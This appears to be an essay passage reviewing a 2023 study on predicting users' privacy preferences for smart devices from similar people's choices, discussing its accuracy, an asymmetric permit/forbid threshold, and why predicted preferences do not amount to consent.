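*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) tested predictions based on similar people, using a survey in which 1,737 people rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was to share various kinds of data. These predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for the average view of all participants and 1.61 for random guesses. For the 100 people whose answers varied most, the error rose to 0.75. To find similar people, the program used about 71 of each person's own answers, far more than most users would give.

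In a further test, 47 people rated the appropriateness of rules the program had predicted for them, mixed with random ones. They rated the predicted rules higher, but only by 24% of the gap between the random rules' score and a perfect score.

One version of the method also makes it easier to permit sharing than to forbid it. Predictions run from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). At full confidence, the program forbids an action if the prediction is below −0.67 but permits it if the prediction is above +0.33. It therefore permits sharing a person's data at a predicted +0.5 but doesn't forbid it at −0.5. The opposite would be safer for private data, and Serramia and colleagues suggest forbidding more readily in sensitive contexts.

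Even an accurate prediction isn't consent. If nine of the ten people most like Ann let an app's developer keep their voice recordings, this is good evidence that she would agree, but she hasn't agreed. There is also a 10% chance that she would object. If having her recordings kept against her wishes would be 100 times as bad for her as being asked a question, the assistant should ask. Skipping the question does the most harm to people with unusual preferences or circumstances, because similar users' choices are the least reliable guide to theirs.

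Serramia and colleagues, who made the original proposal, partly accept this. They would let an assistant skip the question only if the user had already given it permission to make such decisions, and they suggest asking directly in sensitive contexts. The permission justifies the assistant's decision, and similarity only helps it decide well. A user who allowed the assistant to handle "routine" requests may not have had voice recordings in mind, so the permission has to be specific enough to show what it covers.

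The choices of similar users are better grounds for refusing a request on someone's behalf than for agreeing to one. If the assistant wrongly blocks an app from Ann's contacts, she can allow it later, but she can't undo the sharing if it wrongly gives the app access. The assistant could therefore block requests that similar users usually refuse, and ask her about the rest when she isn't in the middle of using an app.
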